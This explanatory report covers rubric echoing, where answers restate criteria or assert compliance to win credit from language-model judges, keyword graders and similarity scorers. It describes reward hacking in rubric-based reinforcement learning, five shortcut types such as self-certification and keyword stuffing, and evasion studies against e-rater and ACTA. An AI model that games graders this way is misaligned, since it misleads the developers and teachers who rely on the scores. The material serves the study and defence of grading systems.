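# Submissions that echo the grading rubric back to an AI judge

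## How AI judges use rubrics, and what counts as echoing one

A written answer echoes a rubric when it repeats or paraphrases the grading criteria, or states that it meets them, without including what they ask for. For example, if the task is to derive a formula, the answer might state that it derives the formula but contain no derivation. If an AI judge accepts that statement as the derivation, the answer gets a higher score than it should. This matters to anyone who relies on automatic grades, including teachers who mark exams with software and developers who train AI models on the scores.

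A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, for scoring an answer. Each criterion names one thing to check, such as a fact the answer should contain, a step it should show, or sometimes a fault it should avoid. The judge is the AI system, now usually a large language model, that decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In education, a rubric traditionally includes more than criteria. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents an open-source framework for grading with language models, describes a rubric as criteria together with descriptions of performance at each level of quality. Developers who use rubrics to train models mostly drop the levels and have the judge answer yes or no for each criterion, which makes these rubrics closer to what a teacher would call a checklist.

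Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, stress that rubrics are written in natural language and are therefore ambiguous. Echoing depends on the criteria and the answer both being prose, because an answer can then repeat a criterion's wording without the repetition looking out of place.

### What a judge reads and returns

A judging call normally contains the question (or the whole conversation), the answer, one or more criteria, and instructions for marking. The judge returns a verdict on each criterion. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 110,000 questions with machine-written rubrics, gives its judge one criterion at a time and asks for a short explanation and a true-or-false value. Under its instructions, an answer must satisfy every part of a criterion to meet it, but need not include every example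 that follows a "such as". Ordinary code, rather than a language model, checks some of the criteria, such as word count or a ban on commas.

Other groups call the judge differently. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the entire rubric into one call and still ask for explanations. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, also send the whole rubric, including the point values, but their training judge returns only a string of true-or-false values. Rao and Callison-Burch make a separate call for each criterion, require a reason, and allow a third verdict, "cannot assess", for answers that give the judge too little information.

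In all of these set-ups, the judge has little to go on besides the text. *Autorubric* supplies no reference answer by default, and the training judge in *OPD Before RL* is given only the conversation and the criteria, so it has to decide whether an answer contains a derivation from the answer's text alone.

To turn verdicts into a score, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average:

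R = sum(w·s) / sum(w)

Here w is the weight of a criterion and s is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not, so R runs from 0 to 1 when all the weights are positive. Gunjal and colleagues phrase criteria about faults positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), while Wang and colleagues give faults negative weights and divide by the positive weights alone, so a bad enough answer can score below zero. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This did best overall in their experiments, but it leaves no verdict on each criterion to inspect.

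A RubricHub question about how the pH of water depends on temperature shows how a rubric assigns points. Wang and colleagues print three of its criteria. An answer gets 10 points for saying that pure water's pH changes with temperature and is not always 7. It gets 9 for mentioning that the auto-ionization of water (the splitting of water molecules into ions) is endothermic, meaning it absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should be reported with the temperature of the measurement.

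Suppose those three criteria were the whole rubric, worth 23 points. An answer that says only that the pH of pure water varies with temperature and is not always 7 earns 10/23, or 0.43. Adding the sentence "The role of auto-ionization is also fully explained" should not change the score, because the sentence doesn't mention that the process absorbs heat. A judge that credits the 9-point criterion anyway nearly doubles the score, to 19/23, or 0.83. This is a false credit, meaning a criterion that one judge marks as met and a stronger judge, or a person, rejects.

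### Where the scores go

Some of these scores go to students. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their framework on RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry exam questions, which human graders had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. On 819 held-out decisions, Google's Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the human graders 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. The disagreements include both harsh and lenient marks, so these figures give an idea of how often such a judge errs but do not measure echoing.

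Benchmarks use the same arithmetic to compare AI models. HealthBench, from OpenAI, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation, GPT-4.1 decides which of them a response meets, and the score is the total for those criteria as a share of the maximum possible. A false credit puts a model too high in a benchmark's ranking, and in training it changes the model itself.

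Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. In mathematics or programming, a program can often compute the reward by checking the final answer or running tests. Open-ended tasks have no such check, so developers have commonly used a scalar reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then gives any new answer a single number. Gunjal and colleagues object that such models tend to fit superficial features such as length and formatting, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. Shan and Shao object that a single number does not show why an answer scored well.

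Rubric-based reinforcement learning replaces that number with a rubric score. In the usual method, as described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), developers write a list of criteria for each prompt, a language-model judge grades the response on each criterion, and the weighted fraction of criteria satisfied becomes the reward. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or while making it worse.

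Many of these projects use group-relative training, usually a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, 8 in those of Wang and colleagues), and the judge scores them all. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. This gives each answer an advantage, which is positive if its score is above the mean and negative if it is below. According to *OR Else* (2026), every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. Any words that echo the rubric therefore receive the same advantage as the rest of the answer.

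Suppose a group of four answers to the pH question all make the same correct point about pH, and one also includes the empty sentence about auto-ionization. That answer scores 0.83 and the other three score 0.43 each, for a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.17. Its advantage is about +1.7, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.6. Training then makes the whole higher-scoring answer more likely, including the empty sentence, and makes the other three less likely even though they contain the same chemistry.

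### Criteria that state the answer and criteria that describe it

An answer that copies a criterion can still have content. All three of the pH criteria are *answer-stating*, meaning they contain the fact they require, so copying one amounts to copying the answer key. Copying the 9-point criterion, for example, produces the statement that the auto-ionization of water is endothermic, which is true and is exactly what the rubric requires.

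An invented criterion for the same question, by contrast, is "derives the pH of pure water at 50 °C from the ionization constant". To meet it, an answer must use the constant at that temperature to calculate the hydrogen ion concentration and, from that, a pH of about 6.6. To echo it, an answer need only say "This response derives the pH of pure water at 50 °C from the ionization constant", which gives no value for the constant, no calculation and no result. This criterion is *answer-describing*, meaning that it names a task or a property of the answer, and repeating it supplies none of the required content.

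Real rubrics mix criteria that reveal the answer with criteria that don't. One geometry problem in RubricHub, about a circle inside a triangle, has 16 criteria worth 110 points. Two of them, worth 15 points together, state the answer, a length of 6 cm. Another, worth 9 points, requires step-by-step algebraic manipulation without arithmetic errors, and its wording doesn't help someone who can't do the algebra.

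The distinction between answer-stating and answer-describing criteria is this report's own. In the nearest published classification, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items, from 500 prompts, by what the judge has to check. Specific assertions, such as the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, carried 49.4% of the weight. Requests to list a number of items carried 17.9%, and bare mentions of a topic ("The response discusses treatment options for X") only 3.3%. If most specific assertions are answer-stating, roughly half the weight in those rubrics is on criteria that state the answer. The share of specific assertions on HealthBench is lower, at 31.6%. These figures are rough guides, because a single category can contain both answer-stating and answer-describing criteria. For example, one HealthBench item in the listing category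 states its answer, that venous dermatitis shares features with other skin conditions.

A judge is right to credit a submission that copies an answer-stating criterion, because the submission does contain the fact. The problem is that the rubric leaked, so the score no longer shows whether the author already knew the fact. Crediting a copied answer-describing criterion is a clear error by the judge. An author can also echo this kind of criterion without a leak, because anyone who reads a question that asks for a derivation can guess that the rubric has a line about one. Rubric echoing therefore includes restating the task as well as restating the rubric.

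### Five kinds of shortcut

Wang and colleagues saw several such habits emerge in their own training runs. Their instructions for a stricter judge list five kinds of text meant to get credit from a grader without supplying the substance. The examples here are invented, and each shows everything that an answer to the pH question includes on the point.

- Addressing the evaluator, by mentioning the rubric, the criteria, the grader or the score: "This response meets every rubric item on water and temperature."
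- Unsupported self-certification, where the answer vouches for its own quality: "The explanation is accurate, complete and well organized."
- Unexecuted answer plans, which list what an answer should contain and never supply it: "Explain how heat affects auto-ionization, then give a value for 50 °C."
- Copied criteria or keywords, without the relation or explanation that the words should express: "Key factors: auto-ionization, endothermic, temperature, neutral point."
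- Repetition or padding, to make the coverage look wider: "Temperature affects pH, so pH depends on temperature, and when temperature changes the pH is affected."

The kinds overlap. "This response derives the pH at 50 °C" is both a copied criterion and a self-certification. Text that addresses the evaluator and text that certifies itself both usually make a compliance claim, a sentence asserting that the answer is complete, is correct or meets the criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word "self-praise" for similar behaviour. An unexecuted plan that replaces an answer is an answer outline, and scattered vocabulary is keyword stuffing. Padding is the loosest fit of the five, because it counts as echoing only when the repeated material restates the question or the criteria.

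### What echoing is not

Prompt injection also works through text inside the answer, but that text contains new instructions for the judge about its role, its marking policy or its output. Wang and colleagues guard against this by telling their stricter judge to treat everything in the answer as quoted data and to obey none of it. That defence is not enough to stop echoing, because an echo makes a claim about the answer instead of giving an instruction, and a judge that ignores every embedded instruction may still accept the claim as evidence.

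Good answers also contain many sentences that resemble echoes. A clear writer says what is coming, uses headings that match the parts of the question, and sums up at the end. Wang and colleagues tell their judge not to penalize headings, summaries, finished derivations or an outline whose promised content appears later. Instructions such as "discuss this with your doctor" are also fine when the user asked for advice. The judge is also told not to let a self-certifying sentence cancel genuine evidence elsewhere in the answer. A simple test is to delete the suspect sentence; if the required content is still there, the sentence was a signpost. Some rubrics even require restatement. In RubricHub's triangle problem, an answer earns 4 points for briefly repeating the given side lengths before solving.

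An answer can also satisfy a rubric in full and still be poor because the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge, then asked a panel of three leading models to compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. This is reward hacking, since the answers did better against the rubric while their quality, as the panel judged it without the rubric, fell. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the rubric did not penalize. A judge that caught every echo would not have prevented it, because the trained model did supply much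 of what the criteria required, along with a good deal that no criterion penalized.

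## Graders that measure word overlap or embedding similarity

Automatic scoring of written answers is much older than language-model judges. ETS, the American company that runs the GRE (an entrance exam for graduate school), has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999 (Attali and Burstein, *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, 2006). Programs of this generation turn an answer into numbers, such as its length or how often certain words occur, and compare them with the numbers from answers that people have already marked, rather than going through a rubric line by line. Later systems use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both approaches measure how closely an answer resembles some other text, and copying from that text is the easiest way to increase the resemblance.

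### How shared words become a score

The simplest scoring program has a list of keywords and counts how many of them appear:

overlap = (keywords found in the answer) / (keywords on the list)

Suppose the list for the earlier question about the pH of water is *auto-ionization*, *endothermic*, *temperature* and *neutral*. The line "Key factors: auto-ionization, endothermic, temperature, neutral point" scores 1.0 because it contains all four terms. The sentence "Hot water splits into ions more readily because the reaction absorbs heat, so its pH falls below 7" contains none of them, so it scores 0 even though it explains the chemistry correctly.

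Essay programs use many more measurements, known as features, and learn how much each one should count. Developers start with essays that people have scored. The program computes the features of each essay, and a regression (a standard way of fitting a formula to data) finds the weights that bring the formula closest to the human scores:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + …

Each f is a feature and each b is its weight. To score a new essay, the program computes the same features and applies the same weights. ETS's *GRE compendium*, a collection of research summaries about the exam, lists e-rater's features, which include measures of organization, style, grammar, spelling and vocabulary level. Only two features concern content, and both compare the essay's vocabulary with that of high-scoring and low-scoring essays on the same question. EASE, an open-source program from the online-course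 provider edX, uses the overlap between the essay's words and the question's words as a feature.

The question's words raise the score because the program learns from honest essays, in which writers who address the topic reuse some of those words and writers who miss it don't. The regression therefore gives the words a positive weight, which applies to every essay, including one with a handful of them pasted at the end. *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, an ETS patent (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), similarly explains that words from the question are probably on topic, so including them could raise a score "without any real contribution to the essay content".

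Developers usually check how well these programs agree with human markers, which can miss the problem. ETS compared versions of e-rater with and without the two vocabulary features. On GRE essays that argue for a position, e-rater's scores correlated with a human marker's at 0.80 with the features and 0.79 without them, while two human markers correlated at 0.74. ETS concluded that the human markers had not given content much weight. Good content and good form may also usually occur together when people write in earnest, so a program could use form as a stand-in for content until somebody deliberately wrote an essay with one and not the other.

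Short-answer questions ought to be harder to pass on form alone, because they ask for particular facts. Even there, a public competition left the best systems divided between some that relied on hand-built knowledge of each question and others that relied almost entirely on vocabulary. Higgins, Brew and colleagues (2014) took the issue as their title: *Is getting the right answer just about choosing the right words?*

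### Writers who tried to mislead e-rater

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002) separated form from content. They invited people with expertise in writing to compose GRE essays that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved, and gave them a description of how e-rater worked, including specific cue words it looked for. Twenty-seven people, including students, linguistics professors and ETS assessment specialists, wrote 63 essays. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, scored the same essays on the GRE's scale of 1 to 6.

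Inflating a score was easier than deflating one. According to the summary in ETS's compendium, 30 essays had writers who expected e-rater to score them higher than the readers would. It did so for 26 of them, and for eight the gap was two points or more. Of the 24 essays whose writers predicted an undeservedly low score, only 10 got one. Across all 63 essays, the two readers' scores correlated with each other at 0.82, but e-rater's correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37.

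The largest gaps came from essays that repeated the same paragraphs, or repeated one paragraph with a reworded opening and a few substituted words. The most successful entry contained the same paragraph 37 times, according to *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (Parekh, Singla and colleagues, 2020). Other essays were rambling or badly argued but used relevant content words, complex sentences or other features that e-rater scored highly. These come closest to keyword stuffing, but the results do not separate the effects of vocabulary and sentence structure, so the study is mainly evidence of broader scoring error. It is also weak evidence of how often real candidates could do this, because the writers had been told how the program worked and had no exam result at stake.

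ETS later added filters to e-rater, some to flag essays that repeat the same substantive words and others to flag essays that share very little vocabulary with the question. The second check is a sensible way to catch off-topic essays, but it gives writers another reason to include the question's words. Before using e-rater on the GRE, ETS tested a set of such warnings. Among essays that human markers had scored 0, the warnings caught 96% of those that took a position and 93% of those that analysed an argument. These were ordinary failed responses, not attempts to fool the program.

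The GRE's procedure gave candidates less to gain from fooling e-rater. From 2008, ETS used e-rater to check a human marker's score. The human score stood if e-rater's was within half a point of it. Otherwise, a second person marked the essay and the candidate received the average of the two human scores. So an essay that fooled only e-rater would have gone to a second marker.

### Measuring the effect of added words

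Inviting people to fool a program is slow, and the result depends on who accepts. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) argued that test organizations should measure the risk of a scoring program being fooled before they use it. They proposed a general framework for this and tried it on open-source programs from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a public competition in automatic scoring.

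The ETS patent describes a procedure of this kind. It starts with a set of real answers and has the program score them. Software then changes every answer in a way that adds no content, for example by appending random words from the question, and the program scores the changed answers. The average difference is the *score lift*:

lift = (1/N) × Σ [Score(changed answer) − Score(original answer)]

N is the number of answers. The change adds nothing that deserves credit, so any increase in score is unearned, and no one needs to mark the changed answers by hand.

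In the patent's example, Higgins and colleagues tested three scoring programs on ten questions. They repeated each answer up to two extra times, added 15 or 30 words from the question, and added up to 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. All three programs were susceptible to some degree to random words from the question. This is direct evidence that echoing can raise a score, because the added words did not form sentences. With the most effective combination of changes for each question, the most vulnerable program, JZ, gave scores that were more than a point higher on average for four of the ten questions. The question's words account for only part of that increase. Repeating the answer two extra times, by comparison, raised JZ's scores by 0.18 points on average.

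In the patent's method, developers then use the results to adjust the program so that it detects the tricks that worked and lowers the score of any live answer that uses them. For instance, if longer answers score too well, the program can flag an answer whose length is more than four standard deviations from the average.

*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) tested a larger set of changes, using 2,600 school essays from the ASAP competition and five scoring models: EASE and four neural networks. One test added sentences from the question's reading passage, to mimic students who pad their answers with it. Other tests added song lyrics, extracts from speeches, true and false statements, and related or unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

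The models scored padded essays differently. One, which stores marked essays and compares new ones with them, gave about half of the padded essays a higher score than the originals. Another, built on a type of network that reads text in sequence, lowered the score of 91.4% of them. EASE raised the scores of 82% of altered essays on average across the toolkit's tests. Its question-overlap feature probably doesn't explain this, because EASE also raised the scores of 83% of essays whose grammar the researchers had deliberately damaged, a change unrelated to the question's words. Kabra and colleagues found that the models treated relevant and irrelevant additions in much the same way, so adding text seems to have mattered more than whether it came from the question.

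People reacted differently. In a survey of 200 human raters, 87.2% gave an essay a lower score after the researchers added related lines from Wikipedia, and 71.6% did so when the essay repeated its own sentences. The average reductions were 38.2% and 15.6%, respectively.

Parekh and colleagues looked for the cause inside two of the neural models. They used integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's score among the words of the essay, giving each a positive or negative share. They then kept only the words with the largest shares. Removing 60% of one essay's words this way raised its score from 20 to 21 out of 30, although the remaining text was ungrammatical. Shuffling all the words in an essay changed the scores by about 7% in one model and 1% in the other. Parekh and colleagues call this "word-soup" scoring.

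A model that ignores word order does not necessarily reward the question's vocabulary, though. In the model whose scores barely changed after shuffling, words like *is*, *was* and *I* often had the most influence, and topic words had less. Parekh and colleagues also mention complaints that Utah's automatic scoring system took marks away from students for including keywords from the question and gave them marks for unrelated text. Whether keyword stuffing works depends on which words a program has learned to score highly, and students may not know which words those are.

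### Keyword lists in Edgenuity

Some pupils correctly guessed how Edgenuity, an online teaching platform that many American schools adopted during the COVID-19 pandemic, graded their answers. In September 2020, the technology site The Verge reported how they were passing its tests. The story began when Dana Simmons, a history professor, saw her 12-year-old son Lazare fail. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020) recounts that she watched him do more assignments and looked at the correct answers that Edgenuity revealed at the end. She concluded that the program was searching for particular keywords.

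Lazare's first short-answer homework scored 50 out of 100. He then began writing two full sentences followed by a list of every word that might be relevant. For a question about how Constantinople's location had helped the Byzantine empire, he added *wealth*, *caravan*, *ship*, *India*, *China* and *Middle East*, according to the extract from The Verge's story in Low (2020). With the word lists he got 100% on every assignment, Simmons wrote in a post that The Independent quoted.

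The two sentences may have contained part of a real answer, so this is not a pure case of echoing. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* gives a purer example, in which other users got perfect scores just by copying the question into the answer box. More than 20,000 schools were using the platform by then, including schools in 20 of the country's 25 largest districts, but short-answer questions made up only a small part of the work. The evidence consists of accounts from pupils and parents, which show that the trick worked on some questions but not how often. Simmons only inferred the keyword search from the results.

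According to *Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, short-answer questions are useful because students have to generate an answer, whereas multiple-choice questions only require them to recognize one. A student who pastes in the question or picks likely nouns out of the lesson avoids that work.

### Cosine similarity

A keyword list has an obvious weakness even with honest pupils, which is that a correct answer in different words gets nothing. Embeddings are meant to solve this. A program turns the answer and a comparison text into lists of numbers, called vectors, and measures the angle between them. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

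cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction, a · b, is the sum of the products of matching entries. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Vectors that point in the same direction have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.

As a simple example, suppose a program represents a text by counting the words *explains*, *entropy*, *increases* and *microstates*, in that order. The criterion "Explains why entropy increases" becomes the vector (1, 1, 1, 0). An answer that repeats the criterion has the same vector, so the cosine between the two is 3 / (√3 × √3) = 1.0.

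A substantive answer might be "Entropy goes up because far more microstates are disordered than ordered." Its vector is (0, 1, 0, 1), since it uses neither *explains* nor *increases*. It shares only *entropy* with the criterion, so its cosine is 1 / (√3 × √2), or about 0.41. If the program marks the criterion as met when the similarity is above 0.8, it rejects this explanation but accepts the echo.

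Adding the criterion's own words in front of the real explanation would fix this. The combined vector is (1, 2, 1, 1), and the cosine rises to 4 / (√3 × √7), or 0.87. The added sentence contains no physics, yet it moves the answer from well below the threshold to above it. An answer that only echoes the criterion gains nothing by repeating the echo, because (2, 2, 2, 0) points in the same direction as (1, 1, 1, 0). Cosine similarity differs in this way from the essay programs that gave higher scores to longer text.

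Detail can lower the score. With a vocabulary of thousands of words, each word in the answer that isn't in the criterion lengthens the answer's vector without adding to the numerator. An explanation that uses 25 different words once each, and shares only *entropy* with the criterion, has a cosine of 1 / (√3 × √25), or 0.12.

Real embeddings come from a neural network rather than from word counts. Each text usually gets hundreds of numbers, and no single number stands for a particular word. Training places texts with related meanings close together, so "goes up" and "increases" should have similar effects. Word order can also make a difference. The explanation about microstates would probably score much higher than 0.41 with a good embedding model, but it still could not score higher than a verbatim copy of the criterion. Identical texts get identical vectors, so their cosine is 1.0, the highest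 possible score, whichever model produces them.

The result depends heavily on what the program compares the answer with. The criterion in this example is answer-describing, meaning that it names a task but supplies none of the content. If the program compared answers with a model answer about entropy and microstates, whose vector is (0, 1, 0, 1), the two scores would swap, so the explanation would get 1.0 and the echo 0.41. A similarity score therefore makes more sense with answer-stating criteria or worked reference answers, which a student can copy only if they leak.

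### Clinical answers made from the question's own words

The most detailed measurements of how a similarity-based grader handles attempts to game it come from medical exams. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested ACTA, a program that marks short answers about clinical cases. The data were 36,735 responses to 71 questions from an end-of-semester exam at medical schools in the United States and Canada. One typical question describes a 26-year-old man with tingling fingers and increasingly weak legs two weeks after a respiratory infection, and asks for the most likely diagnosis, which is Guillain-Barré syndrome.

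ACTA embeds a response, finds the most similar one in a collection that people have already marked, and copies that response's label, correct or incorrect, if the similarity is above a set threshold. It does not compare the response with a criterion or with the question. On real answers, ACTA's F1 score was 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that are accepted.

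The researchers then simulated students who did not know the diagnosis. They generated 14,657 responses by sampling words from the case description, leaving out common words like *the*. Some samples were consecutive words, some came from scattered places, and some included only words that also appeared on a list of medical terms. Another 573 responses were summaries of the case written by ChatGPT. A final 584 mixed a correct answer with plausible wrong ones, a combination that the exam's guidelines count as incorrect. The researchers labelled all the simulated responses incorrect, although three happened to match real correct answers exactly.

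ACTA accepted 6.1% of the responses made from case words, 18.9% of the summaries and 43.5% of the mixed answers. Only the first two rates are evidence about echoing, because those responses repeat the question without giving a diagnosis. Mixed answers do contain the diagnosis, so the headline figure of 43.5% measures how often ACTA fails to penalize hedging rather than how often echoing succeeds.

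Pasting in a summary worked about as well as guessing blindly on a multiple-choice question with five options, which succeeds 20% of the time. The average may hide large differences between questions. When the researchers plotted the embeddings for two questions, the simulated responses overlapped considerably with the correct answers for one and were mostly separate from them for the other.

Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Baldwin and colleagues (2025) that found a similar pattern in a similarity-based system. Five ways of reusing the case description, including keywords chosen by a subject expert, succeeded 6% to 16% of the time. Listing several diagnoses, one of them correct, succeeded 57% of the time.

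Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues then tried several defences. The simplest was to add simulated responses, marked as incorrect, to the collection ACTA learns from. A pasted summary is then likely to resemble another pasted summary more than any correct answer, so ACTA labels it incorrect. In one experiment they added 70% of the simulated responses of each kind and tested ACTA on the rest. In another they trained ACTA on two kinds and tested it on the third, to see whether the defence would work against an unfamiliar trick. They also combined ACTA with four language models trained on medical or scientific text, either by majority vote or by ridge regression, which learns how much weight to give each model. Finally, they asked GPT-4 to mark the responses. The table shows the share of simulated responses that each system accepted.

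| Simulated response | ACTA, no defence | Trained on every kind | Trained on the other two kinds | Other two kinds, with ridge regression | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the case | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 4.0% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 3% |
| Mixed right and wrong answers | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 6.8% | 1% |

Training on every kind cut all three rates sharply, and ACTA still marked real answers well. The results were less even against an unfamiliar kind. ACTA learned to reject most summaries without having seen any, but its acceptance of case words did not improve (6.7% against 6.1%). Ridge regression lowered that figure to 4.0%. It made no real difference for mixed answers. A testing organization using this defence would need to keep adding examples as students found new tricks.

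GPT-4 marked best when given only the question and the response, without sample correct answers, and the table shows those results. It was the best system at rejecting mixed answers and the worst with words copied from the case. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 marked only 100 responses of each kind. With 11 errors in 100, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 19%. Its accuracy on real answers was 93%.

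GPT-4's explanations suggest why copied words worked. In some cases it worked out the diagnosis from the question, then credited the response with a diagnosis it did not contain. It also accepted "Man on anti-malaria drugs shows signs of hemolysis" when the correct answer was hemolysis (the destruction of red blood cells) due to G6PD deficiency, an inherited enzyme disorder. That response restated the patient's symptoms but left out the cause. Replacing similarity matching with a language model therefore did not remove the problem, and other tests have also found that words from the query can mislead language-model judges.

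Real students might do better than these simulations. A student with partial knowledge would choose relevant words from the case, while most of the simulated responses used random ones. But even the expert-chosen keywords in Baldwin and colleagues' study succeeded no more than 16% of the time. The results come from one exam in one subject and may not carry over to longer answers.

### Answer-relevance metrics

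Developers of question-answering systems also use embedding similarity to check whether an answer addresses the question. A well-known example is the answer-relevance metric in RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating AI systems that search documents before they answer. A language model reads the answer, without the original question, and writes several questions that the answer would fit. An embedding model then compares each of these with the original, and the metric is the average similarity:

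relevance = (1/n) × Σ cos(original question, regenerated question)

The procedure is a reasonable way to catch off-topic answers. If someone asks about the causes of a war and the answer lists its battles, the regenerated questions will be about battles, and the similarity will fall.

However, an answer to "Why does the entropy of an isolated system increase?" could simply be "This response explains why the entropy of an isolated system increases." That answer contains almost nothing except the original question, so a language model that has to write a question for it will probably reproduce the original nearly word for word, for a relevance close to 1. The explanation about microstates might lead to "Why are disordered states more common than ordered ones?", which is a reasonable question for that answer but less similar to the original. The empty answer would then score higher than the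 real one.

This prediction is based on how the metric works and is not an experimental result. RAGAS has a safeguard that could change the outcome. The language model also classifies whether the answer is evasive, and an evasive answer scores zero. That check should catch "I don't know", but it may miss a confident statement that the explanation has been given. A simple, direct test would take a set of questions with good answers, replace each answer with a restatement of its question, and compare the two sets of scores.

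A relevance metric only measures whether an answer fits the question, so it can work as intended and still give a wrong answer a high score. This becomes a problem when someone uses the score as a grade. The metric is safer to use alongside a separate check of the content, and a low score is more informative than a high one.

### Negated answers and similarity as a reward

A single word can reverse the meaning of an answer while barely changing its similarity to the original. "The auto-ionization of water is endothermic" has six different words, and "The auto-ionization of water is not endothermic" has the same six plus *not*. The cosine similarity of their word counts is 6 / (√6 × √7), or about 0.93, so a program with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the false statement as a match for the true one.

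A neural embedding can represent the effect of *not*, but how far apart it places the two sentences depends on the model and its training. The clinical study did not include negated diagnoses, so its acceptance rates do not show how ACTA would handle them. The closest measurements are of false statements in essays, and they come from learned essay-scoring models, not cosine similarity. Kabra and colleagues added plainly false sentences to essays and found that two of their five models gave about half of those essays higher scores, though all five treated true additions somewhat better than false ones. In an example from Parekh and colleagues, adding a false fact to the start of an essay raised its score from 24 to 25 out of 30 in one model and left it at 18 in the other.

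Using similarity as a training reward would reward a model for producing these occasional errors. The studies of e-rater, the ASAP programs and ACTA scored fixed sets of answers and didn't train a model to write higher-scoring ones, so the likely effect can only be calculated. Suppose a developer uses group-relative training and rewards a model for the cosine similarity between its answer and the entropy criterion. If three answers in a group of four give the explanation and score 0.41, and the fourth echoes the criterion and scores 1.0, the echo gets an advantage of about +1.7, the same as the answer with the empty sentence in the earlier pH example.

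The wider gap between the scores doesn't change the advantage, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it out. When one answer out of four beats three tied ones, its advantage is √3, or about 1.73, whether it wins by 0.6 or by 0.01. In practice the other three would seldom tie exactly, and the differences among them would reduce the winner's advantage when the gap was small. A better embedding model that scored the explanation at 0.95 still might not protect the training run, because the verbatim echo would score 1.0 and training would make echoing more likely.

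## How a language-model judge comes to credit a restated criterion

A language model reads an answer for its meaning, so it can often tell a derivation from a mere claim to have given one. But GPT-4 credited some of the clinical responses with diagnoses they did not contain, and newer judges still make this kind of error.

### From criterion to verdict

An answer graded on the earlier criterion about deriving the pH of pure water at 50 °C might contain only one relevant sentence, which says that the answer derives it. To grade this correctly, a judge has to work out what a derivation would include, look for each part, and return "false" because none is there. A judge that only looks for the part of the answer that deals with the criterion will find that sentence at once and credit it for being on the right topic and using the right words, without checking for a derivation.

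Ordinary judging instructions may not stop a judge from crediting a restated criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues, like RubricHub, require an answer to meet every part of a criterion and the judge to explain its verdict. In one of their worked examples, about practical ways to reduce electricity use, the sample explanation repeats the criterion and then names the answer's suggestions, LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices. A judge given an answer that only echoes the criterion could repeat the criterion and stop there. The training judge in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is told to mark strictly but can return only true or false, so it gives no explanation. If it wrongly returns "true", there is no record of which passage it relied on. Some instructions try to supply that record by requiring the judge to quote the passage.

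This account of the error is a reconstruction, since a judge's verdict does not directly reveal its reasoning. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example that fits it. A patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open), and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to include a question about where the patient lives. The answer mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but it contains neither that question nor a schedule. The judge still marks the criterion as met.

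Fan and Yoon call credit for a restated criterion "Vacuous Credit", and they partly blame loosely worded criteria. If a criterion says "considers the patient's location" instead of "asks for the patient's location", a passing mention of regions can look sufficient.

They also tested whether judges would give credit without the required content. They had GPT-5.5 make two edited versions of each of 1,000 answers that had received credit during training. The first version removed everything that met the criterion and kept the general statements around it. The second removed the general statements and kept the content that met the criterion. On the first version, GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credits it had given the intact answers, and GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. On the second, they gave 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively.

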